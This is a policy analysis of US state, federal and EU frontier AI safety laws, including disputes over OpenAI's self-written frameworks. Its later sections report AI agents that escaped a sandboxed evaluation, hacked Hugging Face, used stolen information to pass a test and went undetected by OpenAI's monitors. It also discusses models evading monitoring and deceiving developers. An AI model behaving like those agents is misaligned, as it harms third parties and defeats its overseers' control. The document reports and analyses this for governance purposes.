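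Illinois also protects whistleblowers and lets them use its attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Large developers must have one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can see the logs would have a good chance of discovering that the ten advertised passes were really eight. The scoring bug would be harder to find because the logs would also show ten passes, so the auditor would have to rescore the tests.

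An audit can assess whether a developer followed its framework or whether the framework was any good. The FRONTIER Act separates these questions. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework, so a developer with a lenient framework could pass easily. The auditor would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, could have no financial interest in the developer, and could not accept a fee that depended on the findings.

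The biggest developers would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier, who would judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a new model will contribute to a mass killing, so verifiers would have a lot of discretion.

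It is also unclear who could do such checks. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for them exists yet, so the government should do them first and hand them over gradually. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones.

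### Liability and prior approval

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. The threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make the company careful without an inspector having to visit beforehand. Victims' lawyers could demand the test logs and would probably find the two failures, but only after an attack.

Liability is a poor way to enforce honesty in particular. A company faces no liability for a lie that hurts nobody, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives staff a reason not to record worrying results that a court might later read. Still, the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop that other safety duties need, and opposes a blanket safe harbor, which would shield developers from it. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, bills in several states focused more on transparency and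 less on liability.

The strictest form of regulation is prior approval, which requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Drug companies already work under this kind of rule. Government testers could run their own pathogen tests and find the failures before any customer used the model, regardless of what the developer reported in its system card. Of these instruments, only prior approval requires a developer to prove its safety claims before the public has to rely on them.

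The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes close to creating a full licensing system. It would bar the release of certain advanced systems unless their developers took part in a Department of Energy testing program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to the software company ObjectSecurity. The bill's text, as published by the U.S. Senate, calls for a later plan that would recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results.

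How well approval works depends on the agency that gives it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing by the federal AI testing center (originally the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice). Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so the requirement would mean little if the center had too few staff. If an agency could veto releases, the same shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The agency would also have to decide how safe is safe enough, the question that led legislators to settle for plans.

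Some bills offer a compromise in which developers need no permission but the government can stop them in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require new findings. An approval system puts the burden of proving safety on the developer, but the Act would require the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the company.

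### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted several of the stricter forms of regulation in 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut it down fully. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether customers planned to train such a model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offenses.

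Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation in a June 2025 report.

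Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the Board, and the checks on computing customers. Early versions still included independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments in September 2025 removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Newsom signed the bill that month.

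SB 53 does not resolve the objection in Newsom's veto message, because it still covers only the largest models. It also reserves most duties for companies with high revenue, although his expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of powerful models. Newsom more plausibly changed his mind because SB 53 requires much less, and a duty to publish documents does less damage than a ban if it is poorly targeted.

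SB 53 also required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. Anthropic supported it partly because it would formalize existing practices, and warned that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that across the states, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

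New York also scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature first passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

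### The main laws compared

The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act (2024). Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, and models that pose "systemic risk" carry further duties. The law presumes such risk when training a model takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice (2025) gives more detailed guidance. Developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so by other means. The Code's safety chapter uses the same planning approach as SB 53.

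| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| **Main duties** | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, registration | New York's duties plus whistleblower protection | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic risk, also testing, mitigation, security and incident reports |
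| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No company audit; Code requires outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
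| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The largest difference is in the penalties. A developer with €10 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to €300 million in Europe, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. A fine of that size alone would not persuade a frontier developer to delay a release by a week, although a company can commit several violations and a lawsuit brings bad publicity. New York's advantage is that a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, whereas changing the scope of California's SB 53 requires a new vote of the Legislature.

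### The federal position

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute written for frontier developers. For much of the previous two years, federal politicians had argued mainly about whether to stop the states from regulating these developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule. In August 2026 KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described challenges under the order as a possibility.

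*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Trump administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing, in which some frontier developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. This lets the government learn about a model without relying on the developer's word, but a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

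Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its frontier provisions closely follow the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft adds checks by licensed verifiers every six months and allows fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. For a continuing breach, this looks harsher than state law. A report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million under the draft, but $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation. The Forum suggests that the draft's fines may be less severe than state law, which has no clear daily cap. The draft would also raise the federal testing center's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

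In return, the draft would have blocked states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought that overriding state law made it harmful on balance.

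In July the two sponsors turned the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which sorts developers into three tiers:

- All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a framework, a yearly compliance audit and a federal registration.
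- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed verifier.

The spending test improves on SB 53, which exempts developers with little revenue from most duties, even those that spend billions. However, the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

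The bill is weaker than SB 53 on honesty. Its ban on false statements covers only transparency reports, and only developers that "knowingly" mislead, while SB 53's ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement and whether or not it knows the statement is false. An executive who falsely told a journalist that the safeguards had held in all ten tests could violate SB 53 without violating the federal ban. The bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out.

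These gaps matter more because the bill would override state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets and mentions no expiry date. The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and leaves in place general consumer-protection law and laws that protect children. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal rules. But California would probably lose its broader ban on false statements, with no federal equivalent to replace it.

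Supporters of a national standard want to spare companies a patchwork of different state rules. So far those rules differ little. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three state laws nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three states. The argument for a single standard will be stronger if more states pass laws that conflict. Overriding state laws is also easier to defend if the federal law is strict. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

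A later House plan sides with the groups on state law. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had not yet finished the legislative text.

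Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. California is again considering stricter forms of regulation. On November 18, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his administration published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state and for emergency shutdown powers, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

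## What happens when developers write the rules they must follow?

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state holds the company to it. The law "does not prescribe any particular standards", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it shortly before the bill passed. Twice in 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and both disputes were largely about what OpenAI's words meant.

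### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

A developer violates SB 53 if it releases a model that it had promised in its framework to withhold. If it then announces that it followed the framework, it violates the law again by making a false statement.

The good-faith exception applies only to the announcement. Legislators added it, along with many other amendments, to satisfy the bill's opponents. A better reason to have it is that a ban on misleading statements might teach companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, a worry raised by a commenter on the online forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Estimates of such risks are very uncertain, so an executive who could be penalized for a sincere estimate would be wise to say nothing. The exception protects that executive if the estimate was also reasonable.

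The exception can reward a developer for writing its own rules vaguely. If its framework is ambiguous, the developer can choose the reading that suits it and announce that it complied. If a court later prefers the stricter reading, the developer has broken its framework, but its announcement may still have been sincere and reasonable. Vague drafting therefore makes a breach harder to prove and a false claim of compliance easier to excuse. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would remove much of this advantage, but it is unclear whether a California court would treat them like contracts.

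### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company looks for, at two levels called High and Critical, and the safeguards required for each. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

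The framework's entry for High cybersecurity capability has three parts:

| Part of the entry | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Risks | Far more cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that get around OpenAI's own controls |
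| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" |

Safeguards against misalignment protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

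*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards set out in its framework. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that its monitoring of staff use, which happened only after the fact, would not be adequate, but it argued that the safeguards were not required. In a note in the card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only if a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

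OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from getting around OpenAI's controls, and the same entry ties that risk to long-range autonomy. But the autonomy condition appears only in the description of the risks, not in the list of safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims staff can make to show they have dealt with misalignment. This suggests that staff were supposed to argue a model's lack of autonomy in a report on its safeguards, not treat it as a reason to skip them.

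Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also read High cyber capability as requiring misalignment safeguards, but added the word "probably". The Midas Project's reading is better than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's may still be sincere.

Even on OpenAI's own reading, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies. It also reported hacking exercises "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and U.S. government testers found the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, which is closer to what the framework means by long-range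 autonomy. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed the conclusion.

OpenAI's standard of proof is harder to defend. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either.

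The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had operated independently for days. Because these were newer models, the breach does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did make OpenAI's February argument harder to use again.

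### The missing risk tiers

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which led to the September complaint. OpenAI identifies it as its safety framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one that Europe's Code of Practice calls for. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability.

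OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI (2026) had given the same explanation when it published that document in May, before the complaint, but the explanation doesn't account for the missing tiers.

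OpenAI's framework is worded more loosely than Forlini suggests in describing it as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. Before release, models undergo tests meant to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. OpenAI promises to publish only "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", and that part of the document doesn't mention tiers. OpenAI thus made a fairly firm promise to assess most of these risks, but only a vague one to publish something about the assessments, and it did not explicitly promise to publish the tiers.

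OpenAI's duties don't come only from the framework, which weakens that defense. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to report the results of the assessments it conducts under its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). If OpenAI's staff placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, that decision looks like a result, and omitting it even from a summary would be hard to justify. If they never decided, OpenAI would have to argue that using the tiers was not appropriate or practicable.

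The omission also matters more for loss of control than for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI copied its Tier 3 for cyberattacks almost word for word from the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knew that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity could work out the tier. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons, where the High level matches Tier 2. Nothing in the Preparedness Framework matches the loss-of-control tiers as closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes findings about the model's alignment and its ability to evade monitoring, which is one of the abilities that separate Tier 2 from Tier 1. Readers therefore had some of the evidence about the loss-of-control tier, but not OpenAI's conclusion.

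The Midas Project's complaint is therefore weak if it is based on a promise to publish tiers. The missing results for loss of control would be a considerably stronger basis.

### Loose wording

OpenAI chose the phrases at issue in both disputes, and its frameworks contain many more. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI lists examples of such safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist, and its leadership makes the final decision. Months before the first complaint, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework did not commit the company to any particular protective practice.

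Even critics can find the wording hard to apply. After the July breach, several experts thought that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the breach, but conceded that the models might have to exploit a more serious kind of flaw to qualify.

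Google has a similar problem with its promise to run new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

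Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, because nobody has a good measure of how likely a model is to escape control. xAI did commit to a 50% limit on dishonesty, and anyone could see that its coding model had exceeded it. But critics doubted that the test measured the right thing, and Gallagher reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. A precise rule is easier to enforce, but it gives a company a target it can meet without becoming safer.

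### One document for the regulator, another for decisions

OpenAI has a practical reason for keeping two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is much higher than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and a document written for regulators has to use the legal definitions.

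The two frameworks also differ in what OpenAI promises. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The newer framework also omits the misalignment safeguards clause that caused the February dispute. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding. By July, after OpenAI had named the newer document as its framework under SB 53, she was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

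SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to what OpenAI says about the older document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could be liable for falsely claiming to have followed it, but probably not for breaking it.

Anthropic made a similar arrangement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed promises about which safeguards it would apply as its models became more capable. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company's most specific promises therefore remained voluntary, even though it had supported SB 53 partly because the law would formalize what companies were already doing.

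### The freedom to rewrite

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so a company could drop a rule, release a model that the rule would have stopped, and justify the change up to a month later. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the company's Frontier Governance Framework, and material changes go to a board committee "for oversight". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the older framework a "living document".

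SB 53 lets companies choose their own plans and change them as needed, which is why Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing." OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by moving one condition into the list of safeguards before the release.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, which is the hardest promise for a developer to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", an example of the race between developers described earlier. Two policy researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became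 inconvenient.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's claims less honest, because staff who know that a bad test result will stop the company's work have a strong reason to find that the result isn't so bad. Weakening the promise relieves that pressure but gives up the protection the promise was meant to provide.

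OpenAI retained its promise to halt, but it can end a halt without anyone else's agreement once it has specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It may do so only if overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

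The promise did have some effect. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and moved it into isolated testing. OpenAI released Astra about a month later. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had solved the problem or settled for an easier standard.

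### Symbolic and creative compliance

Social scientists have studied similar behavior in other industries. The sociologist Lauren Edelman examined how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Courts gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, even when they did little to reduce discrimination. Adopting measures that have little effect is known as symbolic compliance. Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and society, called it "creative compliance" when someone obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, as when a company structures its debts so that it can leave them off its balance sheet without breaking accounting rules.

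The February dispute fits neither idea well. A creative complier uses the exact words of a rule to get around its purpose. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it appealed to its own intent to get around the wording of a rule it had written. Its framework was also more than symbolic. Because OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, it added monitoring and restricted some users' access, and testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat one of the safeguards.

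The risk tiers look more like symbolic compliance. OpenAI created them in the document it wrote for regulators, released three models without publishing a tier, and continued to make its announced decisions under the other framework. The tiers would not be symbolic if staff used them internally, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Anthropic's arrangement is closest to creative compliance, if Gallagher describes it fairly. The company met its legal duty with a thin document and kept its detailed promises where the attorney general could not directly enforce them. However, McBarnet's idea applies only if the company is frustrating the law's purpose, and the lawmakers who wrote SB 53 deliberately let companies decide how much to promise. A careful lawyer would also advise any client to promise only what it is certain it can do in a binding document.

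Edelman's work also points to the danger that judges will come to treat a well-written safety framework as proof that a developer took care. This has not happened yet. But AI companies invented these frameworks before legislators wrote them into law, so if it did happen, the companies would in effect have defined what counts as taking care.

### The case for letting developers write the rules

The case for letting developers write their own rules starts from the fact that they know the most about their models. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve coauthors argue that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. In the meantime, legislators can learn from companies that design their own methods and publish the evidence behind them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the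 report, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in this debate. One coauthor helped lead the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic, and Ball has since joined OpenAI.

The 2026 disputes support part of this argument. If California had written detailed cybersecurity rules in 2025, it would probably have had to guess at capabilities that no model had yet. OpenAI's self-written rules also gave the public a standard for judging the company. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published its promises, and the group learned of the supposed ambiguity from OpenAI's system card.

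But Ziosi and her coauthors want the government to verify companies' claims as well as trust them, and SB 53 relies much more on trust. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both complaints came from a nonprofit reading public documents. It could compare OpenAI's statements with one another, but it couldn't see whether OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier.

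An audit would not make a lenient framework stricter, so Gallagher prefers the model used in American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. Such a board could draw on the developers' expertise without letting each company choose its own test. It would still have to decide how to measure long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure reliably even with full access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

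## Do incident-reporting laws reveal what goes wrong?

Incident reporting depends less on how a developer words its own promises than any other part of SB 53 does, because legislators defined "critical safety incident" themselves. The first serious test of that definition came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's emergency office said the event fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

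### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could hack. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

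Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own investigation, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The May entry comes from the news site Mission Local.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July 8–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from July 11 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has caught an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
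| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is accurate about the July 19 alert, and acknowledged in the same post that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems.

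The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public.

### Applying the legal definition

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, though only California's law was in force that summer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with each of the four categories in that definition.

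| Category | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or tampering or theft, that results in death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No, because the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly, if it met two further conditions |

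The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had evaded restrictions and used stolen information to pass a test, which looks like deception, but they might simply have tried every available way of solving a problem. Nothing published by late July showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

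The condition about evaluations is easier to satisfy. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits its wording better. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business.

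They thought the risk condition would be the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe somewhat more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries and little financial loss is far from mass death.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't say which threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan listed the ones she had in mind, which covered computing power, spending, casualties and property damage, but not deception. When she asked whether the office had received any reports under SB 53, Snow said it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number.

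### A duty that depends on the answer

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition is circular. A government asks for incident reports to learn whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous the event was, but under these laws the developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether it must report. A city would have the same problem if it required landlords to report a smell of gas only after confirming a leak.

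OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on August 4. Six days later, on August 10, OpenAI's John Lindsay told legislators that he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation.

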